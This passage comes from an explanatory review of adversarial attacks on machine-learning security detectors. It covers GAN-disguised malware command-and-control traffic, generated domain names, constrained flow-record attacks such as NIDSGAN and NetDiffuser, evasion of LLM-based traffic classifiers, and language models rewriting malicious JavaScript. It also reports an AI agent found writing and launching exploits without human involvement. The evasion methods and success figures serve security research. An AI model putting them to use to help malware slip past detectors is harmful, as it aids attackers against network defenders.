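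Slips assigns each flow to a state according to its size, duration and periodicity, which it calculates from the time gaps between the last three flows. This turns the chat recording into a sequence of states. From that sequence Slips builds a Markov model, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current one. In such a model, the probability of a sequence s₁, s₂, …, sₙ is

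P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Suppose in Facebook chat a short, small flow follows another short, small flow 60% of the time. Three such steps in a row have a probability of 0.6³, or about 0.22, while three steps that each occur 5% of the time have a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125. Traffic with many rare steps therefore matches the chat model poorly, even if each flow looks ordinary by itself.

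Every five minutes, Slips decided whether to block the malware's traffic or let it through, provided there had been more than three flows. If there had been fewer than three, it only logged them. Rigaki and Garcia included this minimum because a blocked computer keeps resending its connection requests, which could otherwise have kept it blocked forever.

### Blocking rates

Rigaki and Garcia trained the GAN for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data. They then ran the malware for four hours with each generator, long enough for 48 five-minute windows. The table shows the average percentage of windows with each outcome. The last column is 100% minus the other two percentages.

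| Training epochs | Blocked | Let through | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.44 | 16.88 | 38.68 |
| 100 | 16.72 | 67.37 | 15.91 |
| 200 | 3.16 | 67.54 | 29.30 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 61.39 | 38.53 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 63.42 | 36.58 |

The imitation improved with training. Of the windows in which Slips made a decision, it let through about 28% after 50 epochs, 80% after 100, 96% after 200 and 100% after 400.

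However, the share of all windows that Slips let through stopped rising after 100 epochs. Blocking continued to fall, but the share of windows with too little traffic for a decision more than doubled. Low traffic can bring the blocking rate to zero even if the malware does not imitate Facebook chat at all. Rigaki and Garcia list 0% blocked and 0% let through for an untrained generator, which would mean that no window contained enough flows for a decision.

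The blocking rate also varied between runs. At 100 epochs, its standard deviation was 14.15 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. The paper's submission draft lists five runs in the tables but ten in the text. It also reports a standard deviation of 1.23 points for the 0.08% blocking rate at 300 epochs. That is impossible for an average so close to zero over five or ten runs, so at least one of these figures is probably a misprint.

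### Slower communication

The disguise cut the malware's connection rate at least tenfold. Flu normally opens 75 to 100 connections in five minutes. With the best generators it averaged more than five, and *Arming malware with GANs* (Rigaki, 2018) reports a maximum of 7.5, or one connection every 40 seconds.

Rigaki and Garcia considered this acceptable for an attacker who controls many infected computers and can wait a little for each to respond. It would be a greater problem for one who wanted to watch a screen live or steal large files, since the generator limits both the number of connections and the size of each.

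### Feedback from the blocked malware

Rigaki and Garcia also tested whether the malware could improve its disguise by checking if Slips had blocked it. Every five minutes, the malware tried to open a well-known website and sent the result to the GAN. Depending on the result, the GAN added the latest flow values to its training data, and it then trained for five more epochs.

They started this test with only 35 of their data points. Performance gradually improved, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and they attributed it more to the extra training than to the extra data. The feedback was only one yes-or-no answer every five minutes, and the malware could not tell a window that Slips had accepted from one with too few flows to judge, because the website opened in both cases.

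A later paper, *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), made much better use of similar feedback. Its system, NetMasquerade, first trains a model on a large amount of ordinary traffic. It then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to decide which packets of an attack to change. The only information it needs from the detector is whether test traffic gets through. It evaded six research detectors, including some designed to resist evasion, in nearly all tests.

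### One detector and one kind of traffic

The Facebook experiment involved one trojan, one detector and one kind of traffic to imitate. Few real networks could block everything except Facebook chat. This restriction made evasion harder because the malware had to resemble a specific application, but it also gave the attacker a precise target. The same chat recording was used to train both the GAN and Slips, and the GAN controlled the same three quantities that Slips used to calculate its states.

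The malware's configuration included the length of Slips' five-minute decision window, so the malware could run its checks on the same schedule. An outside attacker would have to discover that length, a problem Rigaki and Garcia left for future research.

A defender who looked beyond timing and volume could have caught the malware. It sent unencrypted web requests to a rented Amazon server, so its content and destination did not match Facebook's. Rigaki and Garcia planned to add encryption and possibly imitate Facebook's certificates and content.

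They did not compare the GAN with a simpler disguise, such as replaying the recorded sizes and time gaps, so it is unclear whether the malware needed a generative model. Rigaki acknowledged in a presentation that the method was "maybe an overkill now".

### Evasion with real packets

Rigaki and Garcia could rewrite Flu to follow whatever the generator produced. In *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, Novo and Morla (2020) considered an attacker who cannot or will not rewrite the malware and instead uses a proxy, a separate program that relays the malware's traffic and can delay packets or add new ones. The proxy can make a connection longer or larger, but not shorter or smaller. Novo and Morla measured how much less effective evasion is when the attacker alters packets instead of features, though they did not use a generative model.

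They collected 7,672 encrypted C2 flows from malware captures published between 2016 and 2019 and added an equal number of normal flows. Their neural network detector classified each flow by 86 features. It missed 2.7% of the malicious flows in the test set and flagged 7.3% of the normal ones.

The attacker had full access to the detector and altered each flow's features x in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

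L measures the detector's error on the flow, and its gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each feature would increase that error. The attack moves every permitted feature by ε in the direction that increases the error. Novo and Morla set ε to 0.3, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Change to the malicious flows | Percentage missed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Any feature, up or down | 95.0 |
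| Duration only, up or down | 58.8 |
| Duration only, up | 35.5 |
| Duration only, up, in packet traces | 26.1 |

For the last row, they changed the timestamps of the final four packets in each recorded flow and recalculated the features. Evasion fell from 35.5% to 26.1%, probably because the delay also changed other features, such as the measured round-trip times. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. Most of the drop from 95.0% to 26.1% came before any packets were changed, from limiting which features the attacker could change and in which direction.

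An attacker who could also add bytes and packets evaded detection more often, 58.9% of the time, but Novo and Morla did not test this attack in packet traces. Multiplying each flow's duration by 100 evaded detection 91.9% of the time and required no knowledge of the detector. However, such long connections may force the malware to contact its server less often, as Flu did when imitating chat.

These results do not contradict the Facebook experiment. As Novo and Morla point out, Slips classified a series of connections between the same two machines, while their own detector classified each flow separately. Novo and Morla also edited recorded traffic, whereas Rigaki and Garcia ran live malware.

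Control over the software strongly affects how often traffic evades detection. In *Tweaking Metasploit to Evade Encrypted C2 Traffic Detection*, Xavier, Novo and Morla (2022) modified Metasploit, a tool that security testers use to simulate attacks. Against a detector trained with knowledge of the modifications, changes at the operator's end of the channel achieved a 90% evasion rate, compared with 50% for changes only at the infected computer's end.

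Retraining helped Novo and Morla's detector, but mainly against the attack it had trained on. After training on examples in which any feature could change, it missed 0.1% of new examples of that kind but still missed 36.1% of flows in which only the duration had been increased. They then repeated the cycle of attack and retraining five times. A detector that kept the examples from every earlier round missed at most 0.1% of the altered flows from any round, but its training set kept growing. When they kept only the latest round's examples and the original data, no version of the detector resisted the attacks from all five rounds.

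Shaping somebody else's traffic as it passes is harder, because a program cannot change a packet after sending it. Rigaki and Garcia suggested that their method could also help people get around internet censorship, and *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studied this use. Its model pads and delays the first packets of a connection so that a censor's classifier labels a blocked application as a specific permitted one. When the model had all the early packets in advance, it succeeded 82.0% of the time on one dataset and 81.8% on another. When it had to process each packet without the later ones, success fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. Flu largely avoided this difficulty because it created its own traffic, so each connection could be planned before it was opened.

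In the easier setting, Wu and colleagues also let the censor and the disguising model retrain in turn for four rounds. The disguise still worked 43.5% of the time afterward. *One-Prompt Censorship Evasion via Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) describes FlowPaint, a diffusion model for the same purpose. A deep-learning classifier detected roughly 70–80% of FlowPaint's traffic, compared with at least 90% of the traffic from two other disguising tools.

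### Generated domain names

Malware also needs to find its server. If it always uses the same domain name, defenders can block that name. Many trojans therefore contain a domain generation algorithm, which produces a long list of names that the attacker can also calculate. The attacker registers a few, and the malware tries names until one works. Defenders have to block every usable name, so they train classifiers to recognise generated names by their spelling.

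*DomainGAN* (Corley, Lwowski and Hoffman, 2019) trained GANs to generate domain names that resemble those of popular websites. The classifier examines the name itself, so this attack avoids the gap between feature space and problem space that exists for network flows. The attacker still needs names that nobody has registered.

An earlier system, DeepDGA, had reduced a random forest's detection rate from 96% to 48%, but it tended to produce very short domain names, which are expensive and often already registered. Corley and colleagues tested the original GAN and two variants with different training objectives, the least-squares GAN (which uses squared errors) and a Wasserstein GAN. They trained all three on a list of the million most popular websites.

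To make training stable, they first trained an autoencoder to compress website names and reconstruct them. They then built the generator around the part that reconstructed names and the discriminator around the part that compressed them. Each GAN then generated a million names.

Six neural network classifiers had distinguished ordinary names from older kinds of generated names with 95% to 99% accuracy. Between 94.9% and 99.6% of the GAN-generated names evaded them, depending on the classifier and the GAN. The original GAN often had the highest evasion rate, but its names were less useful because more than half were repeats and 29.6% of a sample already existed online. For the Wasserstein GAN, 7.4% were repeats and 12.3% of a sample already existed online.

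Corley and colleagues then retrained every classifier on each GAN's names in turn. The table gives the percentage of new names that evaded Invincea, the most accurate classifier before retraining.

| Names used for retraining | Original GAN's names | Least-squares GAN's names | Wasserstein GAN's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 3.24 | 63.69 | 75.60 |
| Least-squares GAN | 36.01 | 7.82 | 56.78 |
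| Wasserstein GAN | 50.95 | 52.54 | 11.39 |

Retraining on one GAN's names worked well against that GAN but left the classifier vulnerable to the other two. The other classifiers showed a similar pattern, although the weakest still missed 61.77% of the Wasserstein GAN's names after training on them. An attacker could therefore regain much of the advantage by switching to another GAN. Corley and colleagues did not report results for a classifier trained on all three at once.

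After retraining, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 78% to 95%. Part of this decline came from a harder test, which now included GAN-generated names. A later study, *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (Drichel, Meyer and Meyer, 2024), found no such decline. It tested 32 attacks that assumed full access to the classifier, and 19 of them evaded unprotected classifiers almost every time. Training on adversarial examples made the classifiers much more robust and also improved their detection of ordinary generated names, including those from algorithms absent from the training data.

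## NIDSGAN and NetDiffuser: traffic records that must stay valid

DomainGAN could generate names freely because any well-formed domain name is a usable input. An attacker has much less freedom with a flow record, because its columns all describe the same packets and must agree. NIDSGAN, a GAN from 2022, and NetDiffuser, a diffusion model from March 2026, produce records meant to evade detection while remaining plausible. Neither fully enforces the arithmetic relationships between columns, and neither produces packets.

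### Why the columns must agree

Suppose a flow meter records a connection with 4 packets, a total of 2,400 bytes and a mean packet size of 600 bytes. An attacker who expects small packets to look harmless might lower only the mean, to 300 bytes. Each value is common in real traffic, but no connection can have all three, since 4 packets averaging 300 bytes carry only 1,200 bytes.

The attacker could make the record consistent by sending half the data or splitting it across 8 packets, but either change would alter other columns.

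A validity check therefore needs two kinds of rule. A range rule limits the values in each column separately, while a dependency rule links columns, for example by requiring that the count times the mean equals the total. The impossible record passes any reasonable range rule but fails the dependency rule.

### How NIDSGAN limits its changes

IDSGAN fixed the functional features of each attack and let its generator change the rest freely. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* describes a stricter design. The generator takes an attack record x and outputs a change Δx, and training minimises a sum of three terms:

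L_G = L_adversarial + 0.1 × L_GAN + 0.2 × L_perturbation

The first term falls as the detector becomes more confident that the altered record is harmless. The second comes from a discriminator that learns to tell altered records from real attack records, which pushes the generator to keep its output similar to real attacks. In IDSGAN, by contrast, the discriminator was the copy of the detector.

The third term is max(0, ‖Δx‖ − 0.3). Here ‖Δx‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with numerical features scaled from 0 to 1. The term stays at zero until the overall change exceeds 0.3. Changing one feature by 0.3 reaches that limit, as does changing ten features by about 0.095 each.

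NIDSGAN then applies two rules. The first rule multiplies each change by a mask of ones and zeros. The zeros block changes to features that the attack type needs, features that the protocol rules out (such as TCP flags in a UDP connection) and categorical columns such as the service. The second rule keeps each feature between its smallest and largest values for that attack class, moving any value outside that range to the nearest limit.

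Neither rule links one numerical column to another. If the mask allowed changes to the mean, the impossible record with 4 packets, 2,400 bytes and a mean of 300 would pass whenever 300 was within the attack class's range. A few extreme records in a dataset can also widen the ranges. NIDSGAN's designers consider these wider ranges a main reason the attack worked better on CIC-IDS2017, with about 3 million records, than on NSL-KDD, with about 126,000 training records.

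### NIDSGAN with less knowledge

The designers tested three levels of attacker knowledge. The white-box attacker, who knows the detector and its training data, had an average success rate of 99%. The black-box attacker, who can train a substitute on the detector's labels for up to 10,000 flows, averaged 85%. The restricted black-box attacker, who can use at most 740 flows for the initial training of the substitute, averaged 70%.

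The designers targeted two published neural network detectors, AlertNet and DeepNet, and a third, IdsNet, which they built. They counted a success when a record's label changed from malicious to harmless, so attacks the detector had already missed did not inflate the result. The table shows the success rate in percent for different numbers of flows, without further queries.

| Flows used to train the substitute | NSL-KDD: AlertNet | DeepNet | IdsNet | CIC-IDS2017: AlertNet | DeepNet | IdsNet |
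|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27 | 27 | 19 | 92 | 96 | 90 |
| 740 | 51 | 52 | 60 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| 1,200 | 66 | 81 | 75 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 3,600 | 88 | 83 | 81 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 85 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

On CIC-IDS2017, the attacker needed only 140 flows to succeed at least 90% of the time, whereas MalGAN needed roughly 1.3 million verdicts. On NSL-KDD, the attacker succeeded at most 27% of the time with 140 flows.

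To improve results with few flows, the designers used active learning, in which a model's trainer chooses the most informative examples to label. The attacker generates records that fool the substitute and sends them to the real detector. The records that the real detector catches show where the two models disagree, so the attacker adds them to the training data with the real detector's labels. With 560 starting flows from NSL-KDD, this raised the attack's success rate against AlertNet from 41% to 63%.

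But active learning uses extra queries, up to twice the initial number. When the designers gave both methods the same total number of queries against IdsNet, active learning helped only at the smallest totals. It raised success from 19% to 24% with 140 queries but lowered it from 60% to 51% with 740, and from 80% to 75% with 2,400. Its main benefit is that the attacker can start with less traffic.

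The designers also compared NIDSGAN with IDSGAN and AdvGAN, an older attack designed for images. With about 60,000 training records and no constraints, all three succeeded 100% of the time. With the mask and range rules applied, AdvGAN's success rate fell to 0% and IDSGAN's to 19%, while NIDSGAN still reached 96%. With 740 records, NIDSGAN reached 75%, while AdvGAN stayed at 0% and IDSGAN at 19%.

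Most of IDSGAN's near-total evasion depended on changes that a stricter validity check would reject. But the comparison favours NIDSGAN, because its designers built it around these rules. The result also does not show that arithmetic errors caused the earlier successes. Zaro's test with recomputed columns suggests they were not the whole explanation.

NIDSGAN's records also fooled simpler classifiers that were not used in its training. On NSL-KDD, the success rate ranged from 44% against k-nearest neighbours to 84% against a support vector machine.

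All these tests used feature vectors. For real traffic, the designers propose adding packets that have no function, changing the pauses between packets, and splitting the contents of one packet across several, but they left experiments on real networks to future work. They also suggest an untested defence based on the attacker's need to probe. A defender could group very similar flows and treat an alert on one as a reason to suspect the others.

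### How NetDiffuser chooses features

NIDSGAN relied on expert judgement to choose which features to protect. In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) replaced that judgement with a statistical procedure. They wanted to alter features that are only weakly related to the others, so that a change would create fewer contradictions in the record.

The procedure first calculates the correlation r between every pair of features, which is 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. It converts r into a distance:

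d = √(2 × (1 − r))

The distance between two features is 0 when their correlation is 1, and 1.41 when their correlation is 0. A clustering algorithm builds a tree by repeatedly joining the closest features or groups. The procedure then cuts the tree at a height chosen with a standard measure of how compact and well separated the groups are. NetDiffuser alters only the features outside the groups. It could change 16 of 39 features in UNSW-NB15, 30 of 77 in CIC-IDS2017 and 27 of 78 in CICDDoS2019, a dataset of distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines.

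Correlation measures dependence imperfectly. Two shares that always add up to 1, like the pair in NSL-KDD that IDSGAN could alter separately, have a correlation of −1, so the formula puts them at the maximum distance, 2, even though each determines the other. A rate equals bytes divided by time, but it may have only a weak linear correlation with either.

Kumar and colleagues count the smallest outgoing packet size among the relatively independent features. They acknowledge that it affects the mean, but argue that the effect is weak enough for their purpose. The minimum still cannot exceed the mean, so if a connection's outgoing packets average 600 bytes, the smallest cannot be 700. Kumar and colleagues looked through a subset of the altered records for implausible values, but their published algorithm has no step that checks totals, means and minimums against each other.

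### How NetDiffuser guides the denoising

Kumar and colleagues trained the detector on half the data and the diffusion model on the other half. To alter a record, NetDiffuser starts with its real values and adds noise over many steps:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_(t−1) + √β_t × noise

Here x_t is the record after step t, and β_t sets how much noise that step adds. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps. After each step, NetDiffuser checks whether the detector misclassifies the partly restored record. If the detector still classifies the record correctly, NetDiffuser calculates the gradient of the detector's error and moves the permitted features slightly in the direction that increases the error. It repeats this a limited number of times before the next denoising step.

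The guidance moves the record towards a misclassification, while the denoising moves it back towards values typical of the training data. Changes that fit typical traffic are therefore more likely to remain in the final record. Kumar and colleagues call the results natural adversarial examples because they resemble real records more closely than ordinary adversarial examples do.

The attack is white-box because it needs the detector's gradient. Kumar and colleagues expect it to also work with gradients taken from a substitute model or estimated from repeated queries, but they left those tests to future work.

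The NetDiffuser paper compared its method with three gradient-based attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each feature once by a fixed amount, as in Novo and Morla's experiment. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes up to 40 smaller steps and keeps the total change to each feature within a limit. Auto conjugate gradient (ACG) takes up to 100 steps and combines each new gradient with earlier directions. NetDiffuser can use any of the three for its guidance, so each baseline had a matching NetDiffuser version.

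### NetDiffuser's results

The target detectors were two fully connected neural networks, one with a single hidden layer and one with five, and two convolutional networks. Kumar and colleagues placed MANDA, a program meant to remove adversarial examples before they reach the classifier, in front of each detector. They also tested a second program of this kind, Artifact, in front of the network with one hidden layer. MANDA looks for records that lie near the classifier's decision boundary or whose label differs from those of similar records. Artifact measures how uncertain the classifier is and how far its internal representation of a record lies from its representations of familiar records.

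Their success rate is not the share of attacks that evade detection. It is the proportional fall in the classifier's accuracy after MANDA has filtered the traffic:

success rate = (accuracy before the attack − accuracy after filtering) / accuracy before the attack

The table compares FGSM with NetDiffuser's version of it when used against the one-layer network. Before the attack, the network's accuracy was 89.12% on UNSW-NB15, 95.30% on CIC-IDS2017 and 99.77% on CICDDoS2019. Accuracy covers both malicious and harmless traffic, so a false alarm also counts as a success for the attack. The last two columns show how well MANDA and Artifact recognised the altered records, measured by AUC-ROC. This is the probability that the program ranks a random altered record as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

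| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy before filtering, % | Accuracy after filtering, % | Success rate, % | MANDA's AUC-ROC | Artifact's AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | 16.43 | 62.23 | 30.18 | 0.918 | 0.999 |
| UNSW-NB15 | NetDiffuser | 65.71 | 46.84 | 47.45 | 0.758 | 0.502 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | FGSM | 5.59 | 70.96 | 25.54 | 0.890 | 0.990 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | NetDiffuser | 70.10 | 70.29 | 26.24 | 0.858 | 0.525 |
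| CICDDoS2019 | FGSM | 1.27 | 84.19 | 15.61 | 0.993 | 0.941 |
| CICDDoS2019 | NetDiffuser | 94.91 | 82.80 | 17.01 | 0.922 | 0.632 |

Without a filter, FGSM is far more damaging than NetDiffuser. NetDiffuser does better only after the MANDA filter has removed many of FGSM's cruder examples, and its lead then ranges from less than one percentage point to 17.27 points.

NetDiffuser's headline gain of 29.93 points comes from the five-layer network on CICDDoS2019, where its success rate was 35.51% and FGSM's was 5.58%. Before filtering, NetDiffuser reduced accuracy only from 99.82% to 97.39%. Accuracy fell to 64.37% after MANDA filtered the traffic, possibly because MANDA discarded many correctly classified records and kept misclassified ones. Most of the measured success therefore came from the filtering, and a network without MANDA would have lost little accuracy.

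The abstract misstates the fall in AUC-ROC as at least 0.267 and in some cases up to 0.534, without separating the two programs. According to the introduction and conclusion, 0.267 is the largest reduction for MANDA and 0.534 the largest for Artifact. The detailed results support the MANDA figure, with AUC-ROC falling from 0.9228 to 0.6562 on UNSW-NB15 with the five-layer network and PGD. MANDA's AUC-ROC fell by much less in many other tests, and in one it rose slightly.

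On UNSW-NB15, Artifact's score fell from 0.9996 against PGD to 0.4656 against NetDiffuser's ACG version, a drop of 0.534. Against NetDiffuser's PGD version, the drop from plain PGD was 0.523. The difference between the two drops is small, and in both cases Artifact did no better than guessing.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the altered records as a whole had moved from the originals. On UNSW-NB15, one such measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, was 0.4904 for FGSM and 0.0043 for NetDiffuser. NetDiffuser's records also preserved the correlations between features better. But these measures describe the whole collection, so they cannot establish that any particular record is possible. Kumar and colleagues did not send any traffic, because NetDiffuser alters flow records and not packets.

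### Attacks on packets and message fields

An attack that changes packets avoids part of this problem, because the flow meter calculates the totals and means from actual traffic. NetMasquerade, by Liu and colleagues, works this way and had a success rate above 96.65% across 80 test scenarios. That figure cannot be compared directly with NetDiffuser's, because the detectors, data and definitions of success differ.

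AdvTG, a system from 2025, uses a language model instead. In their survey *Network Intrusion Detection*, Feng and Sakurai (2025) explain that the model receives the fields the attack needs and generates the others around them. Reinforcement learning selects the fields to change. AdvTG achieved success rates above 40% across six detection models and six datasets. That is lower than NIDSGAN's rate on CIC-IDS2017, but AdvTG produces message fields, which are closer to something an attacker can send than a row of statistics is.

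### Which features an attacker controls

An attacker may be unable to produce a record even if its values are arithmetically consistent, because other machines determine some of them. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, sorts features by how much control the attacker has over them. The attacker directly controls features set by their own computer, such as the number of bytes it sends. They indirectly control statistics over several connections, such as the connection rate, by changing their behaviour over time. They do not control features set by the other computer, the network or the monitoring system, such as the number of bytes a server returns.

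Across five datasets, the attacker directly controlled between 30% and 56% of the features. Direct control is a different criterion from the statistical independence that NetDiffuser uses. For example, Kumar and colleagues list the size of the smallest packet returned by the other computer as suitable for alteration, whereas Li generally treats features of returning traffic as uncontrollable. IDSGAN's generator could change summaries of recent connections, which an attacker controls indirectly at best. The success rates for NetDiffuser and IDSGAN therefore include attacks with changes that an attacker could not make directly.

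Li allowed changes only to features the attacker directly controls and kept the rest fixed. A record can still contradict itself if, for example, the attacker doubles the bytes sent but a column calculated from those bytes stays fixed. Li acknowledges that the method does not enforce such dependencies or check that the attack still works.

### Language models as detectors

Li used this method to compare language models with conventional detectors. A short program turned each flow record into text, and the language model replied with a label such as "Normal" or "Probe". Li tested seven openly available models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Some had additional training on traffic records. Not every model could classify every dataset, so Li kept only the 27 combinations of model and dataset with an F1 score of at least 0.45, averaged over the classes.

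Without querying the target, the attacker trained a substitute model on public data and relied on records that fooled the substitute to fool the target too. The substitute used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Li sent the same altered records to the language models, to LightGBM (another tree-based method) and to a small neural network. For each model, the table gives the percentage of records it had classified correctly but misclassified after PGD altered them, averaged over limits on the alteration from 1% to 50% of each feature's range.

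| Dataset | Features under direct control | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 of 41 | 28.6 | 32.0 | 0.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 of 41 | 29.3 | 32.7 | 6.4 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69.1 | 47.8 | 22.2 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 30.8 | 44.1 | 3.9 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 54.0 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable as LightGBM on RT-IoT2022 and 1.4 times on CIC-IDS-2018. They were about equally vulnerable on the two oldest datasets and less vulnerable on HIKARI-2021. If Li had reported only the average of the two conventional detectors, the language models would have looked worse on all five datasets. But the neural network's low figures probably mean that examples made against decision trees transfer poorly to it, not that it resists attacks in general.

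These figures include altered harmless traffic. For attack traffic alone, the language models' error rate ranged from 39% on NSL-KDD to 78% on CIC-IDS-2018. Even these rates somewhat overstate evasion, because mislabeling one attack as another counts as an error but would still raise an alert.

Some of the errors also don't depend on a well-aimed attack. In a test of one language model on RT-IoT2022, XGBoost-guided changes succeeded 60.7% of the time and random changes of the same size 45.2%. When Li presented the same records in JSON format, random changes did slightly better than guided ones. The model's answers were unstable, and an attacker could exploit that without knowing much about the model.

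Li also tested the effect of a simple validity rule, that counts must be whole numbers. On NSL-KDD, rounding the altered values made no difference when features could change by at most 1% of their range. It reduced the attack's success rate by 3.6% at a limit of 5%, and by 22% to 26% at limits of 15% or more. The FGSM baseline in the NetDiffuser experiments used a limit of 30%, which is in the range where rounding had a substantial effect in Li's test.

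Rounding can also serve as a defence. When Li rounded the controllable features to steps of 5% of their range before classification, the attack's success rate against LightGBM on RT-IoT2022 fell from 14.8% to 5.9%. Rounding reduced success against a language model on that dataset by only 6.8%, and increased it from 39.6% to 45.2% against another language model on HIKARI-2021. Training LightGBM on adversarial examples reduced the success rate by at least 97% on both datasets without lowering its F1 score on unaltered traffic. Li did not test this training on language models or against an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector.

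### Moving to a new network

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, reached a different ranking. They compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they adapted to classify flow records written as text. They used new versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that describe both networks with the same features. They first removed features that might identify the laboratory's machines instead of the attacks, leaving 29.

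When trained and tested on the same network, the two detectors were almost equal, with F1 scores of 0.9966 and 0.9938 on UNSW-NB15. When trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on the other network, a change known as distribution shift, both still caught 87% of attacks, but XGBoost flagged 27% of harmless traffic and RoBERTa flagged 78%. XGBoost's F1 score was 0.8116. RoBERTa's was 0.6582, which might look only mediocre even though RoBERTa flagged most of the traffic. When trained on the other network and tested on UNSW-NB15, both detected less than 4% of attacks.

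This applies to every evasion result from a single dataset. An attacker may not need to alter any traffic if the detector was trained on a different network, and a nearly perfect detection score before the attack does not rule this out.

For the evasion test, Atif and Ali moved each attack record in a straight line towards the average harmless record:

x′ = (1 − ε) × x + ε × μ

Here μ is the average harmless record. At ε = 0 the attack is unchanged, and at ε = 1 all its adjustable features equal the harmless averages. The program then rounded packet and byte counts, removed negative values and kept retransmitted bytes below total bytes. It left categories such as the protocol fixed.

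| ε | XGBoost's F1 score | RoBERTa's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9966 | 0.9938 |
| 0.2 | 0.6191 | 0.9675 |
| 0.4 | 0.8202 | 0.8884 |
| 0.5 | 0.7720 | 0.9448 |
| 0.7 | 0.6552 | 0.9247 |

RoBERTa held up much better. Its false-positive rate stayed at 0.81%, compared with 0.57% for XGBoost, so it was not just flagging everything. XGBoost's score fell, rose and fell again, perhaps because the records crossed the thresholds of different decision trees as they changed.

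Interpolating between two valid records can produce an impossible one. Suppose one connection has 4 packets and 2,400 bytes, a mean of 600 bytes per packet, and another has 20 packets and 6,000 bytes, a mean of 300. The record halfway between them has 12 packets, 4,200 bytes and a mean of 450, but 4,200 bytes divided by 12 packets is 350. Atif and Ali's rules do not correct this kind of error, and the two researchers acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to produce some of the altered flows.

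### Two corrected evaluation errors

Atif and Ali found two mistakes in an earlier version of this test while reviewing the design with the AI model Claude. They verified and corrected both.

The first was a test set that contained only attacks. With no harmless traffic, a detector cannot raise a false alarm, so one that labels everything malicious looks perfectly robust. They added 15,000 unaltered harmless records to the 15,000 altered attacks. The same mistake would matter most in studies of defences. Hu and Tan, for example, retrained their random forest as a defence but gave no false-positive rate for it.

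The second mistake concerned ε = 1, where every attack record had the same values for its adjustable features and the 15,000 records collapsed into a single distinct row. Each detector therefore made one decision, repeated 15,000 times, so the gap between XGBoost's score of 0 and RoBERTa's 0.9959 is less decisive than it looks. Atif and Ali still list this result but base no conclusions on it. Even at lower values of ε, the test contained only about 8,350 distinct attack rows, so its effective size was smaller than 15,000.

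RoBERTa's advantage may not extend to other attacks. Atif and Ali trained it only once for each dataset, and their attack moved all records towards one point without exploiting either detector's weaknesses. On UNSW-NB15, Li's more targeted attack affected language models and LightGBM about equally. RoBERTa was also about 5,800 times slower than XGBoost. It processed on the order of a hundred flows per second, too few for a busy network to check every connection.

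## Language models that rewrite malicious code

A language model can disguise a malicious program by rewriting its code. This produces a new program, whereas MalGAN and IDSGAN produced only lists of features. In December 2024, *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, from the security software company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, described an automated way to rewrite malicious JavaScript, the language that web pages run in a visitor's browser. The rewritten scripts usually evaded the detector. In the real attacks that investigators have described since then, attackers mostly used language models to write code quickly, and only occasionally to search for versions that evade a detector.

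Unit 42 chose rewriting because language models at the time struggled to write malware from scratch. In 2023, criminals advertised models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT for that purpose, but users complained about broken formatting and poor code. That limit no longer holds. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system that Google found on an exposed server. The system compares the code of web applications before and after a security update, finds the flaw that the update fixed, writes an attack and launches it without human involvement.

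### How the search works

Unit 42's search combines a language model, a tool that analyses a script's behaviour, and the detector to be evaded. The detector is a neural network that examines a script without running it and scores it from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious). Unit 42 wrote instructions for the language model, each for one kind of change, such as renaming variables, splitting strings of text, adding code that does nothing, or rewriting a function.

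Each round has four steps:

1. The language model writes a new version of the script for each kind of change not yet used.
2. The behaviour tool checks every version, and the search discards those that behave differently from the original.
3. The detector scores the remaining versions.
4. The search keeps the version whose score fell most and removes that kind of change from the list.

The next round starts from the version kept. This greedy search takes the best immediate step and never goes back, so it can miss a combination that starts with an unpromising change. But with five kinds of change, the model writes at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 versions of each script. Training MalGAN took far more detector verdicts than that, although its trained generator can then disguise further programs without new queries.

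Unit 42 could also read the detector's exact score, which MalGAN's attacker could not. An attacker who sees only "malicious" or "harmless" cannot tell which of several rejected versions came closest to passing. They would have to run the search against a substitute detector and rely on the versions that evade it also evading the real one.

### Why the rewritten scripts still work

With MalGAN, somebody still has to build a program that matches the altered features. Unit 42's search avoids this step by working entirely in the problem space, where the language model edits the script itself. The detector computes its features from the edited script, so the score reflects any side effects of the edit. The search needs no gradient because it only compares these scores.

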